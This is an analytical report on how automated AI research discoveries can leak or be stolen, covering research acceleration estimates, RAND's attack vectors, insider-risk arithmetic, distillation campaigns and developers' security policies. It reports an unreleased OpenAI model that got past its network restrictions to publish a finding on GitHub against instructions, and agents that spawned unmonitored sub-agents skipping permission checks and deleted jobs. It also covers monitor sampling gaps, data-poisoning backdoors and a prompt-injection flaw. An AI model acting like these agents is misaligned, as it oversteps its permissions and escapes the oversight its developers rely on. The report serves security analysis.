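Even if every discovery leaked, a thief would still be short of hardware. If it had a quarter of the leader's chips and its software were 1.5 times less efficient, its effective compute would be about six times lower. Stolen weights would do more to make up for this, because the thief could train its own models on the stolen model's answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute severalfold this way. A rival can collect some answers through a product's ordinary interface, but with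 the weights it can generate as many as its chips allow, and the leader cannot cut it off.

Unless a stolen discovery is a post-training technique, the thief must also train a new model to use it, which adds another delay. Leading developers now train new models often. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If a thief's slower schedule added two months to the time it needed to use a discovery, the leader would be 2.2 times ahead of the thief with the continuing leak and 2.6 times ahead of the thief with stolen weights. The leak would still be more useful than the weights, because slow retraining also delays the use of discoveries that the thief with stolen weights makes itself.

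The assumption that the thief gets the full benefit of every discovery matters more. If only half of the leader's gains carried over, measured in logarithms as before, the leak would raise the thief's efficiency 2.6-fold over the year, less than the threefold gain its own staff could achieve without the leak. The thief would presumably use both the leak and its own research. If the two sets of discoveries didn't overlap and could all be combined, its efficiency would rise 7.8-fold and the leader would be only 1.3 times ahead. If the thief's staff had also found all the leaked discoveries independently, the leader would still be 3.3 times ahead. The quality of the leak and the thief's own research can therefore matter more than another month or two of delay.

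Picking out the useful results also takes skill, because an automated laboratory produces far more experiments than discoveries. A short summary by the leader's staff would be more useful to the thief than a month of raw logs, unless the thief had capable agents to search the logs.

### Whether research automation is compounding yet

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, with an overall range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This shows that improvement has sped up, but not necessarily that it will keep speeding up.

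The result suggests that the model's assumption of a leader whose software efficiency grows tenfold a year is realistic. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute and hardware still contributes a factor of five a year, a speed-up of 1.3 over the field's earlier fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute implies that software efficiency is now growing about 7-fold a year (15^1.3 / 5). METR's main estimate of 1.9 implies about 34-fold. These figures are very rough because the earlier trends describe the whole field rather than Anthropic. METR also warns that its index may overstate the real improvement and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

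Compounding requires more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, and multiplies three quantities to find out:

(gain in software from more research effort) × (gain in research effort from a more capable model) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1

The first quantity plays the same role as r. The paper sets it at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimates the third quantity from the historical relationship between compute and that score. On this estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more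 research for each point.

The paper estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. It gets this figure by taking the report from Anthropic's engineers in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points of progress since February 2025. By this estimate, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be. But Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong.

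The productivity figure alone could account for much of the difference. The paper describes fourfold as very likely too high and cites a METR survey in which respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replaced the fourfold figure, the loop would have to become about four to seven times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range. But the survey covered technical workers in general, who may benefit less from AI than the staff of a leading laboratory.

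An average since early 2025 could also miss a recent change. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If research output had doubled, the condition would be met as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above the older one. But the reports came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

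In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. According to the paper, the gain per point is likely to keep rising as models improve.

One of Naam's arguments looks weaker now than when he made it. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he wrote in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. Anthropic's published estimates at the time did not establish a doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR reached its higher figure of 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who could see only public models had much less reason to think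 that the pace had changed.

Naam's points about diminishing returns and rising costs are harder to dismiss. Noahpinion also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

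AI company leaders have made stronger claims. Dario Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its automated researcher. Amodei and the sceptics may both be right, because people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping with some AI research to fully autonomous or ever-faster progress. The evidence clearly supports the weakest meaning, and METR's assessment supports a substantial speed-up at one company. Nobody has yet shown that the process would keep accelerating if compute and human labour stayed fixed.

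Part of the case for compounding is that AI systems are getting better at deciding what to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Further gains in this skill could remove a bottleneck that faster coding would leave in place.

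Some evidence also suggests that agents run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples on the low branches and leaves the rest to people. METR has tested agents on a problem where people had already found most of the improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a version that was already highly optimised and let each spend up to $10,000. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

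The speed-up may therefore come in spurts. If the hardware code that runs a model's calculations is already 50% efficient, as in an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, automated research can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training consists of two steps that take equally long and agents can improve only one, training can at most become twice as fast. Progress would then slow until agents learned to improve the other step.

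If the leak continued, a thief would receive each burst of progress shortly after the leader did. But agents most easily find improvements that can be tested quickly and automatically, and a rival's agents are most likely to find these for themselves. Discoveries come more slowly on problems where agents still need people to choose the direction and judge the result. These discoveries would probably stay useful for longer and be worth more to steal.

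## How discoveries leak, and why limits built for weights miss them

Much of the security around model weights relies on how hard it is to get such a large file out of a company unnoticed. A discovery can leave in an email or a conversation. Automated research adds new ways for discoveries to leak, because agents write down what they find and may be able to publish it.

### A kilobyte against two terabytes

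Dean puts a leading model's weights at about 2 terabytes. His secrets security levels (SSL1 to SSL5) set a limit of 1 kilobyte a month for discoveries, which is about 170 words of English or 25 short lines of code. The weights are two billion times larger than that limit (2 × 10^12 bytes divided by 10^3), though Dean describes the difference as roughly a millionfold. A millionfold difference would correspond to a theft of 2 megabytes, or about 50,000 lines of code, roughly the size of a complete training pipeline.

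Limits on outgoing traffic work against weight theft because the file is so large. Dean's weight levels require a company to stop an attacker from stealing the weights in under two months, and he expects companies to reach the third level mainly by restricting high-bandwidth connections out of their data centres. To move 2 terabytes in 60 days, a thief has to send out about 33 gigabytes a day. Suppose the company lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave its research servers:

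| What the thief takes | Size | Time to send it at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 TB | 2,000 days |
| Source code of a training pipeline | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| The month's most useful text and code | 10 KB | Under 1 second |
| The most that Dean's levels allow | 1 KB | Under 0.1 seconds |

Getting all the weights out would take more than five years, and by then the model would be worth very little. To delay a single kilobyte by two months, the company would have to cut its outgoing traffic to about 17 characters a day, which is too few for a one-line email.

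Alarms for unusually large transfers would not catch a one-kilobyte discovery either. A company can also keep weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's second security level for weights already bars them from laptops, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating discoveries completely would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. A discovery doesn't even have to cross the company's network, since an employee could read a kilobyte aloud over the phone in a little more than a minute.

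Traffic limits do help protect bulkier kinds of know-how. A carefully filtered training dataset can be as large as the weights, so the limits hinder a thief who wants the data as well as the method about as much as one who wants the model.

In 2025 Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. That value is plausible for a large developer. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, a change that cuts the bill by 10% saves it $100 million a year. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would be worth that much only to a company spending $10 billion a year on training. The value of a secret also depends on who holds it, since the 10% change would save a thief with a $50 million computing budget only $5 million.

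### The routes in RAND's catalogue

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get at a discovery. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six. More than half of the 44 fall into three categories: human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people), physical access, and a mixed group that covers surveillance and unusual ways into a network. The rest include familiar hacking methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords and tampering with a supplier's products.

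The six new vectors exist mainly because people can communicate a discovery to one another, which nobody can do with a file of weights:

| New vector | How it works | Evidence or example in RAND's study |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Someone steers a friendly conversation towards technical details | AI researchers are used to discussing their methods openly, and conferences give strangers a reason to ask |
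| Former employees | People leave with the method in their heads and may not realise that it is proprietary | Experts considered this route feasible even for amateurs |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone reads a screen in passing | Testers at 46 companies succeeded in 91% of attempts in 2016, about half of them within 15 minutes |
| External surveillance | A camera or microphone outside the building picks up screens or speech | One handheld directional microphone has a range of 150 metres |
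| Internal surveillance | A hidden device records meetings where staff discuss results | A carved seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945 hid a listening device until 1952 |
| Data poisoning | An attacker plants training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place when a trigger appears | Anthropic built models that wrote insecure code when the stated year changed, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour |

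Some methods of stealing weights also become more important when the target is a discovery. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of crisps, that vibrated as someone spoke. One overheard explanation might be enough to steal a discovery, whereas a thief after weights could use this technique only as one step in a longer operation, perhaps to overhear a password.

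Experts in RAND's workshop consistently gave human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, the highest priority. Companies can block file transfers and encrypt disks, but these measures don't stop an employee from revealing too much in conversation. Some employees don't know which of the details they work with are secret. One well-placed person may know a whole discovery, including which parts matter, so an attacker who reaches that person may not need to break into anything.

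The experts also judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, down to OC1, the amateur with $1,000. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricking staff into granting access, and compromised open-source software. These routes work mostly because defenders make mistakes, so a company can lose a discovery to someone with very little skill. Dean similarly thought in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important discoveries from a leading American company.

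This ranking is informed opinion, not a count of thefts. Twenty people took part in the workshop, in person or by correspondence. Three had expertise in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. The workshop took place in May 2025, the month Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, so the experts were mostly thinking about companies where people made the discoveries and carried them in their heads.

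### How many people know

In his forecast, Dean counts people as having privileged access if they may see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes from the past 30 days. Any one of these insiders could therefore leak more than the kilobyte his levels allow. He estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to discoveries, and expected about 2,000 to have it in 2026. In his scenario, the company then cuts the number to 200 during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year.

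He initially assumes that 0.5% of these people are compromised, actively leaking to the other side either as spies or under coercion. This roughly matches the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. He forecasts that the rate will peak at 1% in 2026.

If each of n people has the same independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

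| People with access | Expected number compromised at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 10% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 removes 80% of the expected spies, but the chance that at least one remains is still above 50%. If every compromised person could pass on more than a kilobyte, the company would have to limit access to about ten people at the 0.5% rate, or five at 1%, to meet Dean's 95% standard. Most research programmes run by people could not work with a group that small.

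The formula unrealistically assumes that everyone is equally likely to be compromised. If a foreign intelligence service has 100 possible targets instead of 1,000, it can put ten times as much effort into each, so each person's risk of being compromised may rise as the group shrinks. Closer vetting of a small group lowers that risk. Dean expects the two effects to roughly cancel out after 2026.

The calculation also leaves out people who have lost their access. If a company cuts the group from 1,000 to 100, the other 900 still remember the discoveries they worked on, and some will take jobs with competitors. The risk from them falls only as those discoveries go out of date. The calculation also omits people who leak by accident, who were one of the RAND experts' main concerns.

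### When agents do the research

The drop Dean describes, from 2,000 people to 100, depends on automation. Once agents run most of the experiments, a company needs fewer people who understand the latest results, and it can keep those people in small, separate groups. A traditional spy or a talkative employee then becomes less useful to an attacker.

Agents leave a much fuller written record than human researchers, who never write down much of what they learn, such as why they dropped an idea or which setting tends to cause trouble. A spy who hears about human research may misunderstand it or forget an important number. Agents work through text and code, and one agent can continue another's work only if the first has left a record. Their files can contain the exact settings of every run, including the failures, and a thief can copy those files accurately without understanding them.

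If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform wrote 1 megabyte of notes, code and results a day, together they would write 30 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes in 60 days, nearly as much as the weights in Dean's comparison. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would then protect the complete logs quite well, because a thief would need a month to send out one day's output. It would not protect the short summary that the company's own researchers use to see which experiments worked. A thief with access to an agent inside the network could also use it to search the logs there and send out only what it found.

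Even when fewer people have access to the records, AI tools can open other ways to reach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant may have permission to read more of a company's code than any single employee does. If someone asks it for help with one project, it may suggest methods from another project that the person isn't allowed to see. Outsiders can exploit such tools too. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects by feeding it hidden instructions.

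The insider formula cannot estimate this risk because it assumes that people go wrong independently, whereas thousands of agents may be copies of the same model. If an attacker has poisoned that model's training data, every copy has the same hidden flaw, and replacing one agent with another does not help.

### A discovery that published itself

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a leak that happened without theft. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest on which METR also tested agents, and its task was to train the small language model in as few steps as possible.

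The learning rate sets the size of the small adjustments that the training program makes to a model's weights at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, in a phase called the cooldown, so that the model settles. OpenAI's model found a better cooldown schedule, named PowerCool, in which the rate follows a curve called a power law. PowerCool improved the result significantly.

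OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results to GitHub as a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read. The model followed those instructions, got past its network restrictions and opened pull request 287.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own submissions. Six successive world-record entries cite it, and over those six the record fell from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was evaluating on the speedrun. Opus found the pull request, built PowerCool into its solution and credited the source. A discovery made by OpenAI's AI system had helped a competitor's model set a record, although neither company had arranged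 to share anything.

The commercial loss was probably small. The contest uses a small model, and a schedule that works well there may do little for a large one. The later entrants also added their own ideas, so PowerCool does not account for the whole improvement from 3,030 steps to 2,890. But a leading company could have lost a valuable training method in the same way, and people who had read the pull request would still know the method after it was closed.

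The case also shows how an ordinary conflict between instructions can cause a leak. Research agents read contest rules, software guides and published papers, any of which may contradict the company's instructions. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to do better. It also paused internal use of the model, added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately, and then restored limited access.

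RAND's catalogue lists 44 vectors, which describe methods available to an attacker, and none quite fits this case. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analysed their workshop discussions, they used the label "misaligned AI exfiltration" for an AI system that leaks data through unintended behaviour, but they did not include it among the 44. A company that planned only for those vectors could therefore overlook the possibility that its own automated researcher would publish a result.

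### Learning from a released product

Companies also reveal something about their discoveries whenever they sell access to a model. Researchers have even sent queries to OpenAI models through the ordinary interface and recovered part of their weights, the tables that convert words into numbers. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much an attacker could recover this way.

Distillation is more practical on a large scale. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the developer doesn't need the teacher's source code or weights. Companies often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

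In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Defense One (2026). Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. If each answer were about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), all the answers together would take up about 64 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of the weights in Dean's comparison. Each account would have received less than 3 megabytes. A limit on outgoing traffic cannot stop this, because the company sells answers to its customers. The company instead has to work out which accounts belong together and what their owners are doing with the answers.

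In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, as reported in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory on 8 September that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

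China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also used (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The NSA, FBI and CISA also accept in their advisory that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about whether training on another developer's answers at this scale, through disguised accounts, amounts to theft.

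The distillation campaigns do not give the student's developer the discoveries behind the original model, although Kratsios described them as a way to "extract American breakthroughs". Suppose a company finds a new way to train a model to reason. A student can learn to imitate the reasoning in that model's answers, but the answers do not reveal how the company built its training tasks, which settings it used or what it tried without success. The student's developer gets some of the method's benefit but cannot repeat the method on a stronger model. In this respect, distillation is closer to a partial theft of the weights than to a theft of discoveries.

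Distillation can save a rival a good deal of research. Attackers mostly want the model's written reasoning steps, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, and companies teach models to produce these through reinforcement learning, which is difficult and takes a lot of data. Kratsios's memo says that the copies match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. But it also says they do not reproduce the American models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The number of exchanges shows how hard the distillers tried, but it is weak evidence of how much their models improved.

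Distillation through a product also works only on models the company has released. According to Financial Express, Anthropic has since reported further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China and says they targeted its generally available models. While a developer uses a new model only for its own research, a rival who wants the model's answers, or the methods behind it, has to get them from inside the company.

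## What today's security thresholds protect

AI developers' security policies are meant to stop rivals from taking a company's secrets. Most use thresholds, which require the developer to protect a named asset to a stated level if a model can do something dangerous. The asset is nearly always the model's weights, even when the dangerous capability is AI research.

### How a threshold works

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary "if-then commitments" (Anthropic, 2026), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

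In the second version of its policy, Anthropic (2024) committed to testing whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. If it could, the company had to meet at least its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which was meant to protect the weights against most attackers. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard that would stop states from stealing the weights, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. As an early warning, it also tested whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

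A threshold like this can leave something valuable exposed if the test detects the capability too late, if the required security level is too low for the likely attackers, or if the policy covers the wrong asset.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because the test results had been hard to interpret. Some models were clearly near a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security levels alone, since RAND had judged that its own top level could not yet be reached without help from national security agencies.

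### When Anthropic counts research as automated

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets the current threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. In the second, the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

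Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth a year. The baseline is the fastest pace that developers sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, is close to this threshold. It corresponds to a 65-fold gain on the policy's scale (9^1.9), and METR's confidence interval extends well past a doubling. The estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR thought the earlier pace might have been unusually slow, and the policy also requires that further acceleration be likely. In its August Risk Report, published before METR's assessment, Anthropic said its models did not meet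 the threshold. According to Webull, Anthropic had become less confident about how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

The July revision also clarified that automation does not count if it only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year but would now grow only threefold without AI, because the easy ideas are gone. If automated researchers restore ninefold growth, they account for half of the year's progress, measured in logarithms. The company would then hold many machine-made discoveries without meeting the second test.

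METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) made the related criticism that the overall argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic partly concedes this in its policy, which suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible.

### What crossing the threshold requires

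Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to reach a particular level of security. Separately from the company's own plans, the policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that nobody, including a group backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using their products or stealing their weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level for weights, WSL4, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

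There are two exceptions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it promises to match their precautions or wait until it can match them.

The first promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If a rival stole enough discoveries to catch up, the promise would no longer apply, even if the weights had never left Anthropic's servers.

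The policy names weights because it is meant to prevent catastrophic harm. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model immediately. A stolen training method doesn't make that possible. This reasoning applies less well to automated research. Anthropic set the threshold for automated research partly because very fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power, and a state could also use stolen discoveries to speed up its own progress.

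Anthropic's account of the danger has moved away from theft. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It explained that the threats from automated research involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within and generally did not depend on stolen weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. He wrote that the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop employees from stealing the weights if they had any access to systems that process them, and that outsiders did not know how many employees had such access.

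The same exclusion would leave a much larger gap in a standard for discoveries, which many more employees need to know.

### Clauses that reach beyond weights

Anthropic's documents do mention know-how in several places. The clauses differ in how binding they are and in what they are meant to prevent:

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 security plans, October 2024 | Non-binding description | Weights, training techniques, hyperparameters and "high value IP" |
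| Policy version 3.4, recommendations | Advice to the industry | Theft of weights, and misuse of models by insiders |
| Policy version 3.4, company plan | The company's stated plan | Records of all critical AI development, and research into extreme security |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, October 2026 | Public goals that may change | Attempts to compromise "model weights, model training, etc." |

The clearest clause on know-how, and one of the oldest, is in Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it would sort data by sensitivity and give employees access according to their roles. It named training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, among the material to restrict, and planned to monitor access to model weights and "high value IP". A summary page listing six successful changes to the training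 process would fall under both the restrictions and the monitoring. But Anthropic described the plans as non-binding and did not say which attackers the restrictions on know-how should stop.

Anthropic's earlier post *Frontier Model Security* went further in principle, urging governments and leading laboratories to protect advanced models, their weights and "the research that feeds into them".

In its current Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims by July 2027 to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise weights and training. Compromising training could mean tampering with a training run or copying the method behind it, and the wording doesn't specify which. The two threats call for different defences, because a company can detect tampering by checking whether its code has changed, but copying leaves the code unchanged.

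The roadmap's goal of "eyes on everything" is more useful for protecting discoveries. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development, along with AI systems that search those records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such a system might notice an employee opening the notes of projects unrelated to their work, or an agent preparing to post a result outside the company. But central records also put much of what a thief would want to read in one place.

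Another project tests isolating research along with the model. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small mock-up of the company's main research workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks with only limited remote connections. In May the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on physical security to match. It now plans to move inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments in the near future. That would protect the weights on those systems but do much less for research notes kept elsewhere.

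Anthropic is also becoming more careful with its own risk reports. It used to share the unredacted versions with all staff with regular clearance. Since July, its policy has required only that at least 200 employees see them, because some of the information is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation. On Dean's assumptions, even a group of 200 would probably include someone compromised.

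The policy also lets Anthropic redact training methods from the public versions as intellectual property. So the company recognises that its know-how is valuable and wants to keep it private. But it has no rule that sets how well this know-how must be protected once a model reaches a given capability or a given discovery is made.

Even for weights, outsiders mostly have to depend on Anthropic's own account of its progress. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds the company's roadmap and risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting.

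### Other companies and the law

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a lower first threshold for AI research. A model reaches it by helping every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a higher standard of security. At a second threshold, for fully automated research, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These thresholds also depend on what the model can do, regardless of what it has already found.

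Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security levels on the risk of weight theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the original version in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. The levels ran from 0 to 4, and a company would need level 4 to have any chance against a priority operation by one of the most capable states. At the time, Google DeepMind put itself at level 0.

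The laws mainly require disclosure. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the measures that have begun to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. If a company's framework covers only weights, requiring the company to publish it adds no protection for discoveries.

The legal texts that name an asset also name the model. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This duty applies whether or not the model can do research. The law also lets developers keep know-how private by redacting trade secrets from what they publish, without requiring them to secure it. The EU code, published in July 2025, asks signatories to state which attackers their security should withstand and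 to protect unreleased weights. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident.

A company could therefore lose a year of automated research and have no specific duty under these clauses to tell anyone. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which proposes federal law, would not clearly change that. The first kind of critical safety incident it defines is the unauthorised removal, or deliberate and malicious modification, of a model's weights (Anthropic, 2026).

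### Whether the thresholds miss discoveries

The case for giving discoveries the same protection as model weights is that a capability test doesn't cover what earlier models found. It sets the protection only for the model that passes, starting on the day it passes. Suppose a developer's model falls just short of the threshold in March and spends the spring running experiments, and its successor reaches the threshold in June. The developer tightens security around the new weights, but the first model's findings are already in code, documents and the memories of hundreds of employees. Those findings may account for much of the successor's ability.

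A model's general capability also doesn't reliably show how valuable a particular result is. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, though it could not replace a research team. The thresholds don't account for a discovery's value or how long it will stay useful, which are what a thief would care about.

In a 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on RAND's highest security level, said that discussions of AI security had focused less on the theft of algorithmic secrets than of weights. According to Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a thief who knows a company's methods can also sabotage its work more precisely. That gives a developer a reason to protect even a discovery its rivals could not use, such as one that only works at a scale they cannot afford.

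Against this, many of the measures that companies adopt for weights also protect research. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten security controls, which a cybersecurity blogger summarises in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Only two are specific to weights or other very large files:

| Controls in the report | Effect on theft of a one-page discovery |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Almost none |
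| Approval by two people for access to weights | None, unless the company extends it to research files |
| Approved software only; hardware security keys; authorised devices | Make it harder for an outsider to break in |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts; rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations | Make a stolen administrator account less useful |
| Network segmentation; restrictions on where cloud data may be stored | Help if research files are inside the protected area |
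| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Helps if it can recognise a small leak |

Eight of the ten controls could therefore make it harder to steal discoveries, at least for outsiders. An amateur with a stolen password would often also need a security key, whether the target was the weights or a shared drive. These controls do little to stop theft by someone who is allowed to read the research. The report redacts its caveats for six of the ten controls, so outside readers cannot tell which controls have gaps.

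The difference is clearest in monitoring, which is more likely to catch the theft of weights than the leak of a discovery. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors review 25% of important tool calls made by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. If sampling is random, an agent that leaks a discovery in one action in this other traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of having it reviewed. With 100 such actions, the chance that at least one is reviewed rises to 18% (1 − 0.998^100). Removing two terabytes of weights takes a long series of actions and sets off other alarms. A leak that is reviewed could also go unrecognised, because the monitors mainly look for misbehaving models.

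The August report also describes an incident in which this kind of monitoring failed completely. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. If the agent had copied a file of results instead, nothing would have been missing to alert the company. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

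Protecting weights also directly protects discoveries, because stolen weights reveal some methods and can give the thief the automated researcher itself. No plan to protect discoveries would work for long if the weights were easy to steal. But good security for weights blocks only one of the ways someone could obtain a discovery.

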